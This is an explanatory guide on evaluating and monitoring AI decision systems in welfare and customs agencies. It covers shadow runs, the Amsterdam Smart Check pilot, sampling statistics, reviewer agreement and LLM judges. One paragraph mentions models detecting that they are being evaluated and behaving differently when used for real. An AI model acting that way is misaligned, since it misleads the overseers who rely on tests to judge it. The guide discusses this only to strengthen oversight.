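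A shadow run also reveals practical problems that a prepared test set hides. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends freezing the model first, then checking whether the data arrive, how much is missing, how long the system takes to answer, how it performs for different groups, and how often it is used on patients it was not built for. An agent that takes actions is harder to test this way. If it drafts a letter asking an applicant for a missing payslip, the agency has to block the letter, so nobody learns how the agent would have handled a reply.

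There is no standard procedure for a shadow run, which is called a silent trial in medicine. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025. It found wide differences in how the studies described and justified these trials, and no formal guidelines for health care. The agency will have to write its own plan, including how long the run should last. One month may be too short if applications change with the seasons or the tax year.

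### Random cases before a pilot

A shadow run can't fully test a system that chooses whom to investigate, because staff learn the truth only about the people they investigate. If the model flags someone the staff passed over, nobody finds out whether the flag was correct.

Vethman, Schaaphok and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation of Benefits and Risks for AI*, propose evaluating a model on a random sample before piloting it. In their example, a public body picks 100 welfare recipients at random and inspects them in the usual way. It then checks which of the 100 the model would have scored as high risk and which ones other inspectors would have chosen. Although neither the model nor these other inspectors influenced who was inspected, the body can count the frauds each would have found or missed and the honest people each would have selected.

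The main argument for testing on a sample before a pilot is safety, because public bodies often discover serious faults during pilots, when the system is already affecting people. The sample is also free of the habits and suspicions that shaped the old inspection data, so the organisation can use it to check its assumptions, such as how common fraud is. The organisation can collect the personal characteristics it needs to compare groups, and judge the model against current practice instead of perfection. It can also see that a model trained on past practice is not objective merely because it is a computer program. The test may also lead the organisation to ask whether predicting fraud was the right goal, since many breaches of the rules are unintentional.

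Vethman and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Inspectors may find less fraud for a while, and may be less thorough when they know a case was selected at random. People may find even a random inspection stressful. Small samples also contain few frauds. If 10% of recipients are committing fraud, 100 inspections will find about ten. A model that would have caught all ten could still be missing up to 26% of frauds, by the exact form of the calculation above. A serious comparison between groups would need far more than 100 inspections.

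Because inspectors do not see the model's recommendations before they inspect, the exercise also can't show how they would react to them. They might defer to a high score, ignore it, or search harder because of it. Shadow runs have the same limit. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes hiding the output as an advantage because it removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. However, hiding the output also meant that the run could not measure that bias.

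The agency needs a separate test of whether caseworkers correct the system's mistakes. It could give them a batch of closed applications with the system's proposals attached, including some proposals known to be wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they correct. If the test goes well, the agency can begin a small live pilot. For AI agents in pathology, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that a person approve the system's actions during the pilot, that the system have limited privileges, and that there be a tested way to continue the work without it.

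### Smart Check in testing and in use

Amsterdam followed much of this advice but still got unexpected results when it tested Smart Check. After training the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. The city changed how much weight each past case carried in the training, and most of this gap disappeared. In 2023, it tried the model on incoming applications, nearly 1,600 of them according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

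| | In testing | In the live pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding applications that needed investigating | 20% more accurate than caseworkers | No better than caseworkers |
| Number of investigations | Fewer expected | More |
| Wrong flags by nationality, after reweighting | Dutch and non-Dutch about equal | Dutch applicants more likely |
| Wrong flags by sex | Men 14% more likely, before reweighting | Women 22% more likely |

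The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, still states that the model can judge which applications deserve investigation "better than a staff member".

Nobody has fully explained the change. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the score for a flag too low. That fits the training data, in which cases needing investigation were far more common than in real life. A higher cut-off would have reduced the excess flags, but it is less clear why the bias reversed. Some of the reversal may be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men (both figures are assumptions), a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 146 women and 120 men wrongly flagged. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in twelve even if the model treated both sexes alike.

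The accounts also differ on the design. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. This is a single case, but it shows that a careful test on real past applications can give wrong results for both accuracy and fairness.

### Why good results may not carry over

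A mismatch between training cases and real ones is the most common explanation to look for. The pilot applications were also more than a year newer than the test applications, and who applies for welfare and why can change in that time.

Systems that can give different outputs for the same input are also harder to test. If a language model handles a borderline application correctly nine times out of ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing an error, while ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing at least one. Running many random cases once each is still the right way to estimate the error rate. Running a smaller number of cases repeatedly shows which applications get different answers on different days, which is a fairness problem in itself.

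Staff may change their behaviour once they can see the system's output. Amsterdam planned for this with work instructions and training, and an employee was supposed to check whether each flagged application deserved investigation. An agency can find out whether such precautions work only by testing them with real staff and real output. Suppose caseworkers who decide without seeing the output would correctly approve half of the applications that the system wrongly refuses. If the agency expects them to catch the same share once they see the output, but they start to accept whatever it says, twice as many wrong refusals will reach applicants as the agency expected, even though the system has not changed.

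Some models may also recognise a test. Rao and colleagues mention instances in which models detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. This concern does not apply to a scoring model like Smart Check, which only turns 15 data points into a number. For a language-model agent, the agency should make test applications look like real ones and send them through the usual channels. A shadow run helps because it uses real applications, as long as the agent's instructions do not mention a trial. If the error rate rises sharply at launch while the cases and staff remain the same, the agency should also consider whether the agent had recognised the test.

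### Recording the baseline and fixing the thresholds

The baseline should come from the shadow run if there is one, because its cases are closest to those the system will handle. The benefits agency would record an error rate of 8% for refusals and 1% for approvals, each with a margin of uncertainty, and break the errors down by class and by group of applicants. It should also record figures it can collect without reviewers, such as the share of applications refused and the share with missing data, because a change in these may be the first sign of a problem.

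The process that an AI system is meant to replace needs a baseline as well. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' decisions and found that they, too, wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, in their case women and Dutch nationals. The city went back to this process when it dropped Smart Check. That may have been the right decision, but without the measurement the city could have believed the process was neutral.

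Once the agency has a baseline, it can set action thresholds. It might investigate if wrong refusals exceed 11% in a monthly sample, a threshold that allows for some chance variation, and have a caseworker confirm every refusal if the figure exceeds 14%. It might stop automatic refusals immediately if it finds that a critical error came from a repeating fault. These values are illustrative. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that practical standards for action thresholds and review frequency are still incomplete. Each threshold should have a named person who must act when it is crossed.

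The agency has to keep enough records for someone else to repeat the test. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some results differed from its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. An auditor will want the exact version of the model and its instructions, the list of test cases and how the agency drew them, the reference answers and who gave them, every output, and the thresholds with their approval date. If the agency later changes the system without repeating the tests, it should record why.

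## Choosing which decisions to review

Once the system is live, the benefits agency has to keep comparing its error rate with the baseline, but it can review only a few hundred of the 40,000 decisions each month. It can choose them in three ways. In a random sample, it picks decisions by chance with known probabilities, so it can project the result to all 40,000. In a stratified sample, it draws a separate random sample from each group of decisions, such as refusals and approvals. In targeted review, it picks decisions that look risky, which finds more errors per hour but does not by itself give the overall error rate. An agency that wants both to measure errors and to correct them therefore usually needs to combine random sampling with targeted review.

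### A simple random sample

The agency starts with a list of every decision the system made that month, and a random number generator picks 400 of them. The list has to be complete. If it leaves out decisions that staff later changed, for example, it leaves out many of the errors. Taking the first 400 decisions of the month or letting reviewers choose does not produce a random sample. Reviewers also shouldn't replace a file they can't find with one they can, because the missing files may be the ones with problems. The agency should keep the list and the generator's starting number so that an auditor can repeat the draw.

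Suppose the reviewers find 7 errors in the 400 decisions, or 1.75%. A different 400 might have contained 4 errors or 11, so the agency needs a confidence interval, the range of true error rates compatible with the sample. The Wilson interval works well for the low error rates and small samples that are common in this kind of review. It contains every rate p that lies close enough to the observed rate, p̂, for chance to explain the difference:

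|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of decisions reviewed. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation if the true rate is p. For a 95% interval z is 1.96, because chance variation stays within 1.96 standard errors about 95% of the time. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

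With p̂ = 0.0175 and n = 400, this comes to (0.0223 ± 0.0137) / 1.0096, or about 0.9% to 3.6%. The interval accounts only for chance in which decisions were sampled, not for reviewers' mistakes, which the next section covers.

An interval of 0.9% to 3.6% rules out a disastrous overall error rate, but it leaves the rate for refusals, where errors do the most harm, very uncertain. Only a tenth of decisions are refusals, so the sample will contain about 40 of them (usually between 28 and 52). If 3 of the 40 are wrong, the observed error rate is 7.5% and the Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 20%. The agency could not tell whether the error rate for refusals was well below the 8% baseline or more than double it.

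Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For these refusals it gives an interval from −0.7% to 15.7%. The lower end is impossible because an error rate can't be negative. The upper end is too low, which is more dangerous for a monitoring team. If the sample contains no errors, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the system never makes errors.

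### Sampling refusals and approvals separately

The agency can get a better estimate of the error rate for refusals with the same amount of work by drawing 200 refusals and 200 approvals. If the reviewers find 16 errors in the refusals and 2 in the approvals, the estimated error rates are 8% for refusals and 1% for approvals.

| | Simple random sample of 400 | Stratified sample of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
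| Refusals | 3 wrong out of 40: 3% to 20% | 16 wrong out of 200: 5% to 13% |
| Approvals | 4 wrong out of 360: 0.4% to 2.8% | 2 wrong out of 200: 0.3% to 3.6% |
| All decisions | 7 wrong out of 400: 0.9% to 3.6% | 1.7% after reweighting: 0.8% to 3.6% |

The interval for refusals is less than half as wide as before, but the interval for approvals is wider because the agency has reviewed fewer approvals.

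The stratified sample contains 18 errors in 400 decisions, or 4.5%, but this is not the system's error rate, because half of the sample consists of refusals and only a tenth of all decisions do. To correct for this, the agency multiplies each group's error rate by its share of all decisions:

0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.7%.

Reweighting gives the right overall figure but no extra precision. The standard error of the weighted estimate is

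√(0.1² × 0.08 × 0.92/200 + 0.9² × 0.01 × 0.99/200) ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66 percentage points, against 0.65 for a simple random sample of 400 at the same error rate. For the overall figure, the 400 stratified reviews are worth about 382 simple ones, which is the value of n behind the 0.8% to 3.6% in the table. The agency has moved effort from approvals to refusals, and most of the uncertainty about the overall rate comes from approvals because there are so many of them.

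A different split would make the overall estimate slightly more precise. If the error rates are near 8% for refusals and 1% for approvals, reviewing 93 refusals and 307 approvals minimises the overall standard error, at about 0.58 percentage points. The agency would then have a less precise error rate for refusals. It has to decide which figure matters more before it draws the sample, and for a benefits agency that is probably the one for refusals.

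The weights should be the current month's shares. Real overall rates can change because the mix of cases has changed, as happened at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP overpaid 8.5% of spending on Universal Credit, its largest benefit after the State Pension, in 2025-26, down from 9.7% the year before. The rate across all benefits fell by only 0.1 of a percentage point, to 3.2%, partly because Universal Credit had grown from 22.3% to 25.7% of spending. DWP overpays only about 0.2% of the State Pension, which makes up nearly half of its benefit spending, so the auditors also publish the overpayment rate without it, which is 6.0%.

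Besides separating refusals from approvals, the agency could draw separate samples by office, type of household or software version, but each group that needs its own figure needs a sample large enough to produce it. Reviewing 200 refusals a month from each of five groups of applicants would take 1,000 reviews a month.

### How many decisions to review

The right sample size depends on the error rate that the agency must be able to detect. For a fault that should never happen, the agency can use the 3/n rule in reverse. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, reviewers must examine about 3/p decisions, where p is the share of decisions that the fault affects.

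Refusals have a baseline of 8%, however, so finding one error proves nothing. The agency has to distinguish the normal rate, p₀, from a higher rate, p₁, at which it would want to act. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the higher rate, it needs approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

reviews. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% and the value 0.842 from the 80%. For a baseline of 8%, and half an hour per review, the formula gives these figures.

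| Error rate in refusals that the agency must not miss | Refusals to review | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | About 1,220 | 610 |
| 12% | About 325 | 163 |
| 16% | About 90 | 45 |

The stratified sample of 200 refusals is too small to reliably detect a rise to 12% in the share of refusals that are wrong. Under the illustrative threshold from the baseline, the agency investigates if more than 11% of the sampled refusals are wrong. A true rate of 12% would then trigger an investigation only about 62% of the time. With 325 refusals and a threshold of about 10.5%, the chance is roughly 80%. The agency could instead combine several smaller monthly samples, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm and need their own rules.

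The table also shows that the number of reviews needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. Detecting a rise of two points takes nearly four times as many reviews as detecting a rise of four points. If a manager asks for a system that detects "any increase", the agency won't have enough reviewers, so someone has to specify the smallest increase the system should detect.

Organisations often review a fixed percentage of decisions, such as 1%. This is a poor rule because the precision of a sample depends almost entirely on how many decisions it contains, and very little on their share of the total. If three offices of different sizes each review 1% of their decisions and find errors in a tenth of those reviewed, the largest office will have the most precise estimate of its error rate.

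| Decisions per month | Reviewed | Wrong | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 2% to 40% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 40 | 7% to 13% |
| 4,000,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 9.7% to 10.3% |

The small office has learned almost nothing, and the largest has spent 20,000 hours on precision it probably doesn't need. A percentage rule also gives a new system the least review in its first weeks, when it handles few cases and nobody yet knows how it behaves in use.

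The share of decisions reviewed matters only when it is large. If the small office reviewed 400 of its 1,000 decisions, the standard error for that month would shrink by a factor of √(1 − 0.4), or about 0.77, because fewer unreviewed decisions would be left to estimate. For 400 out of 40,000, the factor is 0.995, which the agency can ignore.

### Adding a targeted part

A random sample wastes much of the reviewers' time if the aim is to find errors, since more than 98 of every 100 decisions are right. Suppose the agency also has a filter that marks 400 decisions a month as risky. It might look for incomes just above the limit, missing documents, decisions made in the first days after an update, or cases similar to one an applicant complained about. If 100 of these 400 decisions are wrong, reviewers find an error every two hours. In a random sample of 400 of the other decisions, they would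 find about 6 errors, or roughly one every 33 hours.

Targeting is also the only practical way to find a rare fault that someone already suspects. In the earlier example of 40 applicants with an unusual mix of circumstances, a caseworker who suspects the problem can search for that mix and examine every matching case.

Targeted review finds only the kinds of error that the filter looks for. If the system starts to misread a new type of payslip in otherwise ordinary applications, the filter will miss those applications and the targeted results will look the same. Changes in the results are also hard to interpret. A rise from 25% to 35% in the share of targeted decisions found to be wrong could mean that the system has become worse, or that somebody has improved the filter. Reviewers can tell which only by checking the randomly selected decisions.

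The agency must not simply add the two parts together. In this example, reviewers found 106 errors in 800 decisions, or 13%, which is nearly eight times the true rate. To combine them properly, the agency counts each reviewed decision as 1 divided by its chance of selection, a method that statisticians call Horvitz–Thompson estimation. Every flagged decision was certain to be reviewed, so each counts once. Reviewers saw 400 of the other 39,600, or one in 99, so each of those counts 99 times. The estimated number of errors is

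100 × 1 + 6 × 99 = 694,

or 1.7% of the 40,000 decisions.

The same method reproduces the result of the stratified sample. A refusal had a 200 in 4,000 chance of being drawn, so each one counts 20 times. An approval had a 200 in 36,000 chance, so each one counts 180 times. The 16 errors found among refusals and the 2 found among approvals give an estimate of 16 × 20 + 2 × 180 = 680 errors. The method also works if the agency gives each decision a chance of being drawn that rises with its risk score, as long as it records that chance when it draws the sample.

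This correction works only if every decision has some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a group that reviewers never see. The chances also shouldn't be too unequal. One more wrong approval in the stratified sample would have added 180 errors to the estimate and raised the overall rate from 1.7% to about 2.2%. If some decisions counted 2,000 times, a single error could raise the estimate enough to make a good month look alarming.

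Agencies without a statistician can use a simpler method. They draw a random sample from all decisions, including the risky ones, and calculate the error rate from that sample alone. They use the targeted reviews only to find and correct errors. If a flagged decision is drawn at random, it stays in the random sample. This method discards some information, but it is hard to misapply.

There is no standard formula for dividing reviewers' time between random and targeted review. It makes sense to first make the random sample large enough to detect the error rate that the agency must not miss, then spend the remaining hours on targeted review. When an agency cuts its reviewing budget, random review is often easier to cut because it finds so few errors per hour, but without it the agency can no longer estimate how often the system is wrong.

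### Finland's rules and its customs service

Finnish law requires quality control of automated decisions. The rules are in *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), published in the statute book, Suomen säädöskokoelma, which amended the law on information management in public administration. The act took effect on 1 May 2023 and gave authorities 18 months to make existing systems comply. The sections most relevant to reviewing decisions require the following, closely paraphrased from the Finnish.

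| Section | What the authority must do |
| --- | --- |
| 28 a | Document the rules by which the system decides, clearly and fully enough to show that they are lawful. For at least five years, be able to show which rules decided an individual case and at which stages a person took part |
| 28 b | Before launch, and whenever it changes the procedure, make sure that the procedure matches this documentation. Document the main quality-assurance measures and name a person responsible for them |
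| 28 c | After launch, monitor the quality and substantive correctness of the cases decided automatically, and manage the risks. Take corrective action without delay on finding an error in the procedure that may affect the content of a decision. Document the error, its effects and the correction. Name a person responsible for quality control and for handling errors |
| 28 f | Use suitable technical measures, based on a risk assessment, to make sure that the data are up to date and correct |

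Section 28 c requires the authority to correct the procedure and document the effects of the error. It can hardly do this without looking for other affected cases, so the section covers the repeating faults described earlier. The five-year duty in section 28 a makes that search possible. The act does not set a sample size, selection method or acceptable error rate, so an authority could claim to monitor correctness with a random sample, a targeted one or a mixture. An agency in another country that copied these sections would still have to make every choice discussed above.

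Finnish Customs issued about 3.76 million decisions in 2022 and resolved about 96% of them with an automated system, which used rules that people had written in advance and no learning AI. From time to time, it gives officials cases that the system could have decided, choosing some by risk criteria and others at random.

With a few exceptions, Customs lets the system make a decision only when the system accepts the customer's declaration, and officials handle the rest. This protects customers from automated refusals, but it also means that most of the system's mistakes will be declarations it should not have accepted. Importers who have paid too little duty have no reason to complain, so random checks are more important there than in a service where wrongly refused people can appeal. Reviewing a fixed percentage would be particularly wasteful at this scale, since 1% of automated decisions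 would be 36,000 cases a year.

An agency that copies this arrangement should also record what the system would have decided. Otherwise, when an official takes over a case before the decision, nobody can compare the system's answer with the official's to count errors.

### Britain's targeted benefit reviews

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) selects benefit claims for review in two separate ways. It draws statistical samples from five or six benefits each year to measure fraud and error. It also runs Targeted Case Review to find incorrect payments. In these reviews, staff check Universal Credit claims that DWP described to Parliament as "at risk of being incorrect", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). DWP is now testing a machine learning model to choose the claims for Targeted Case Review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*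 reports that staff will still make every decision about a claim and that DWP is keeping some of the model's criteria confidential.

The hit rate of a targeted review is the share of reviewed cases that turn out to be wrong. In 2024-25, staff found 20% of the Universal Credit claims they reviewed to be incorrect, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that IBTimes UK cites, gives a similar figure of 21%. DWP chose these claims because they looked suspicious, so the hit rate doesn't show what share of all Universal Credit claims are wrong.

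The sampling results also do not show how many claims are wrong, because they measure money. Overpayments made up 9.7% of Universal Credit spending in 2024-25. Suppose DWP pays the same amount on every claim. If half of the payment on each incorrect claim was an overpayment, 19.4% of claims would be incorrect, and targeting would be hardly better than picking claims at random. If the claimants in the incorrect cases were entitled to nothing, only 9.7% of claims would be incorrect, and targeting would be about twice as good as chance. To measure how much targeting helps, DWP would need the share of incorrect claims in a random sample that reviewers had checked in the same way as the targeted claims.

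A change in the hit rate is just as ambiguous. DWP had expected reviewers to find errors in 24% of the claims, but they found errors in 20%. The shortfall could mean that the selection was poor or that fewer claims were wrong than DWP had thought. The new model will make such changes harder to interpret. If it selects claims better than the current method, the hit rate will rise even if payments are as accurate as before. DWP would then mislead the public if it reported the rise as growing error among claimants.

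The hit rate is useful for measuring the burden on claimants because it is calculated as a share of the people DWP reviewed. The Administrative Fairness Lab worries that large-scale reviews cause needless stress to people whose claims are correct. At a 21% hit rate, nearly four in five of the people reviewed had correct claims.

#### A model with a control group

DWP already has a better design for a different model, which assesses requests for an advance on a first Universal Credit payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff receive a mix of requests that the model scored as high risk and requests from a random control group. They see no risk score and do not know that the model made the referral, so they can't search harder in the cases it flagged. In 2024/25, the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

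This comparison is much stronger evidence than a hit rate alone, because the control group shows what reviewers would find without the model. But the ratio doesn't show the two rates behind it. The model would be three times as effective whether reviewers rejected 3% of its referrals and 1% of the control group, or 60% and 20%. In the first case, 97% of the people it flagged would have gone through a review that found no reason to reject them.

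DWP still can't say precisely how much fraud there is in advances. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter from DWP's permanent secretary, gives a range of £0 to £60 million for 2024/25 and says the estimate is imprecise because DWP has no formal random enquiry programme. DWP paid out about £0.8 billion in advances that year, so fraud could be anywhere from zero to about 7.5% of the total. The range for 2021/22 was £20 million to £85 million, which overlaps the later range, so fraud may not have fallen even though the estimate has.

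Hit rates for separate groups of claimants have the same limits. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how often the model referred each group with how often staff then rejected the referred requests. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected the two groups' referrals at about the same rate. It made more referrals for some age groups than for people aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of those referrals were correct. DWP judged that the model was still reasonable to use, but decided to retrain it.

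Those comparisons are good evidence of which groups face more unnecessary checks. They can't show how much fraud the model misses in each group, but the random control group could if it included enough people from each.

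## Judging whether a decision was right

When a system is rarely wrong, reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the system's, and the confidence interval doesn't account for them. Suppose reviewers catch every wrong approval but also fault 2% of the correct ones. If 1% of approvals are actually wrong, reviewers will report an error rate of about 3%, and about two-thirds of the approvals they fault will be correct.

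### A review procedure

The reviewer needs the full case file: the application, payslips, letters, notes of phone calls and any records the system drew from elsewhere. The reviewer also needs a written standard that goes beyond the law and settles questions such as what counts as regular income and which date matters. If an applicant sent a missing payslip two weeks after the refusal, the refusal may have been correct based on the file at the time but wrong given the facts. Reviewers who have no rule for this will each invent one, so the agency might have them record whether the decision was right on each basis.

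The reviewer should answer without knowing what the system decided. Somebody else has to remove the decision, any risk score, and documents that give the decision away, such as a refusal letter or an appeal form. Refusals and approvals should arrive mixed together. Once the reviewer has entered an answer and a reason, the software locks them and shows the system's decision. If the reviewer then notices an overlooked document, they can add a second answer, but the original stays on record.

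A second reviewer then repeats a random fifth of the sample without seeing the first reviewer's answers. Ideally, the second reviewer also checks all remaining cases where the first disagreed with the system, because there are few of these and they will include many of the false alarms. For a sample of 400, this adds about 100 reviews, or 50 hours. When the two reviewers disagree, a senior reviewer reads both sets of reasons and decides, still without knowing which reviewer agreed with the system.

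An agency that saves money by rechecking only the cases where a reviewer faulted the system will bias its results. These rechecks can remove false alarms but can't find errors the reviewer missed, so the measured error rate can only go down. Rechecking a random fifth of all sampled cases also covers those where the first reviewer agreed with the system, and each missed error found this way represents about five in the whole sample.

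### Reviewing the steps as well as the result

For a system that acts in many steps, reviewing the final result is enough to estimate how often applicants get the wrong decision, but it won't show whether the system reached a right decision by luck. Suppose the income limit is $1,500 a month and an agent overlooks an applicant's second payslip, so it records $900 instead of $1,300. The approval is still correct because both amounts are under the limit. The next applicant earns $1,700, but the agent overlooks a payslip for $400, records $1,300 and wrongly approves the application.

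The agency should therefore review the log of every wrong case, and also the logs of a small random sample of cases with a right result, to find faults that have not yet done any harm. It should also review steps that affect people directly, because an agent that writes to an applicant's employer may have caused damage even if it later grants the benefit. If reading a log takes another half an hour per case, reading all 400 sampled cases would take 200 hours, while reading the 18 wrong ones from the stratified sample and 40 others would take 29.

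The reviewer should judge the result before opening the log, because the log contains the system's answer. Comparing each action with the documents is also better than relying on the agent's own explanation of what it did.

### How far reviewers agree

The cases that two people reviewed show how reliable the reference answers are. Suppose two reviewers independently judge 100 refused applications, collected over several months from the random fifth.

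| | Reviewer B: entitled | Reviewer B: not entitled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer A: entitled | 4 | 4 |
| Reviewer A: not entitled | 4 | 88 |

Their raw agreement, the share of cases in which they gave the same answer, is 92%. But most of these cases are easy, and two reviewers who each picked 8% of the files at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

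By chance, the two reviewers would both say "entitled" in 0.08 × 0.08 of the cases and both say "not entitled" in 0.92 × 0.92, so they would agree in 85.3% of cases. They actually agreed in 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The low value reflects their disagreement about wrongful refusals. At least one reviewer thought the agency had wrongly refused somebody in 12 cases, and they agreed on only four of them.

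Kappa depends on how common each answer is. If the reviewers had each found half of the applicants entitled, the same raw agreement of 92% would give a kappa of 0.84. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives a real example from AI testing. One of the researchers scored 200 model responses without seeing an automated judge's labels. The researcher and the judge agreed on 80.0% of the responses, well below 92%, but kappa was higher than in the example above, at 0.598, because failures and successes were more evenly balanced. Agreement was lower with three categories than with two, so an agency should not ask reviewers for finer grades than it needs.

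No single cut-off for kappa suits every kind of decision. Kappa is also imprecise with only 100 cases. The 95% interval around 0.46 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The agency will usually learn more by reading the eight disputed files than by tracking small changes in kappa.

### When experts legitimately differ

The senior reviewer can settle disputes that come from carelessness. If reviewers disagree because the written standard doesn't cover a question, such as whether a one-off gift is income, the official responsible for the benefit should decide, add the answer to the standard and have the affected cases scored again.

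Some questions require judgement under the law, such as whether somebody had a good reason for missing a deadline. Two competent reviewers can apply the standard properly and still reach different answers. If the agency forced a single reference answer, the system's error rate would depend on the senior reviewer's preference. The agency can instead accept either answer and report the disputed cases separately. If 16 refusals in a sample of 200 were judged wrong and five of those were disputed, it would report that 5.5% were clearly wrong and that 8% were wrong or disputed.

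Reviewers should still check whether the system tends to decide disputed cases the same way. Human caseworkers would probably decide some of them for the applicant and some against. A system that always decides them against the applicant in effect applies a policy of refusal, even if each refusal is defensible on its own.

### The pull of the machine's answer

Hiding the system's answer from reviewers takes some effort, but seeing it can sway even experienced ones. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists each assessed mammograms from a set of 50, while an AI system suggested a category on the standard scale for breast images. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, whatever their level of experience.

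The briefing also describes a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. EDPS suggests that people may do this because they feel less qualified than the system, or fear the consequences if they override it and it turns out to have been right. Quality reviewers could feel the same pressures, particularly if they report to the manager who bought the system.

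The experiment used difficult images, not benefit files, so the size of the effect at the agency is unknown. If reviewers who could see each refusal accepted half of the wrong ones, they would measure an error rate of 4% instead of 8%, and the agency's estimate would miss 160 wrongly refused people a month. The agency could test for this by hiding the answer in a random half of its reviews, but it would need about 435 refusals in each half to detect a difference of that size reliably. The closed-case test suggested earlier for caseworkers is quicker. If reviewers caught 27 of 30 errors when the answer was hidden and 15 of 30 when they could see it, the agency would have evidence of the effect after about 30 hours of work.

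EDPS mentions staff training and displaying the system's confidence as ways to reduce the effect. These may help caseworkers who have to work with the output. Reviewers don't need to see the output before they decide, so hiding it until then is simpler and more certain to work.

### AI reviewers and their false alarms

The agency's staff can't read all 40,000 decisions a month, but an AI reviewer could. An AI reviewer is a second model that judges the monitored system's output. Researchers call these models "LLM judges" because they run on large language models. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that they can evaluate millions of responses in minutes. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), they became popular because human scoring is too slow and costly for continuous evaluation. Some newer ones work through a series of explicit checks before giving a verdict.

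AI reviewers make systematic mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that their verdicts can change with the wording of the instructions and the order of the answers. It also finds that most existing set-ups either treat the verdicts as correct or apply rough corrections, such as asking the same question several times.

How good an AI reviewer is depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of wrong decisions it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of correct decisions it clears. Suppose the agency's AI reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%.

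| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions | 544 | 136 | 680 |
| Correct decisions | 1,180 | 38,140 | 39,320 |
| All decisions | 1,724 | 38,276 | 40,000 |

The AI reviewer flags 4.3% of decisions, although only 1.7% are wrong. It rarely flags a correct decision, but correct decisions are so common that false alarms outnumber real errors two to one.

The flagged share can be corrected if the agency knows both figures. With a true error rate e, the flagged share is

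e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for e gives

e = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In this example, the result is (0.0431 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0131 / 0.77, or 1.7%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978 to correct the results of imperfect screening tests.

Correcting the count doesn't show which flags are false, so people still have to read all 1,724 flagged files to find the 544 real errors. That takes 862 hours, or about 1.6 hours per error. Reading refusals at random takes 6.25 hours per error, so the flags are an excellent filter for targeted review.

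The raw flagged share is also a poor measure of changes in the error rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The agency's AI reviewer overstates error rates below 13% and understates those above it. If the system's error rate doubled from 1.7% to 3.4%, flags would rise by only 30%.

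#### How accurately the agency must know the reviewer

The corrected figure depends heavily on specificity. If the agency believed specificity was 98% when it was really 97%, the formula would give 3.0%, because 1% of the 39,320 correct decisions is 393 false alarms, more than half the number of real errors. Sensitivity matters much less here. If the agency believed it was 90% when it was really 80%, the formula would give 1.5%.

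The agency has to estimate both figures by comparing the AI reviewer's verdicts with human ones, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the result. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in the terms used here is

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − e)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + e² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)².

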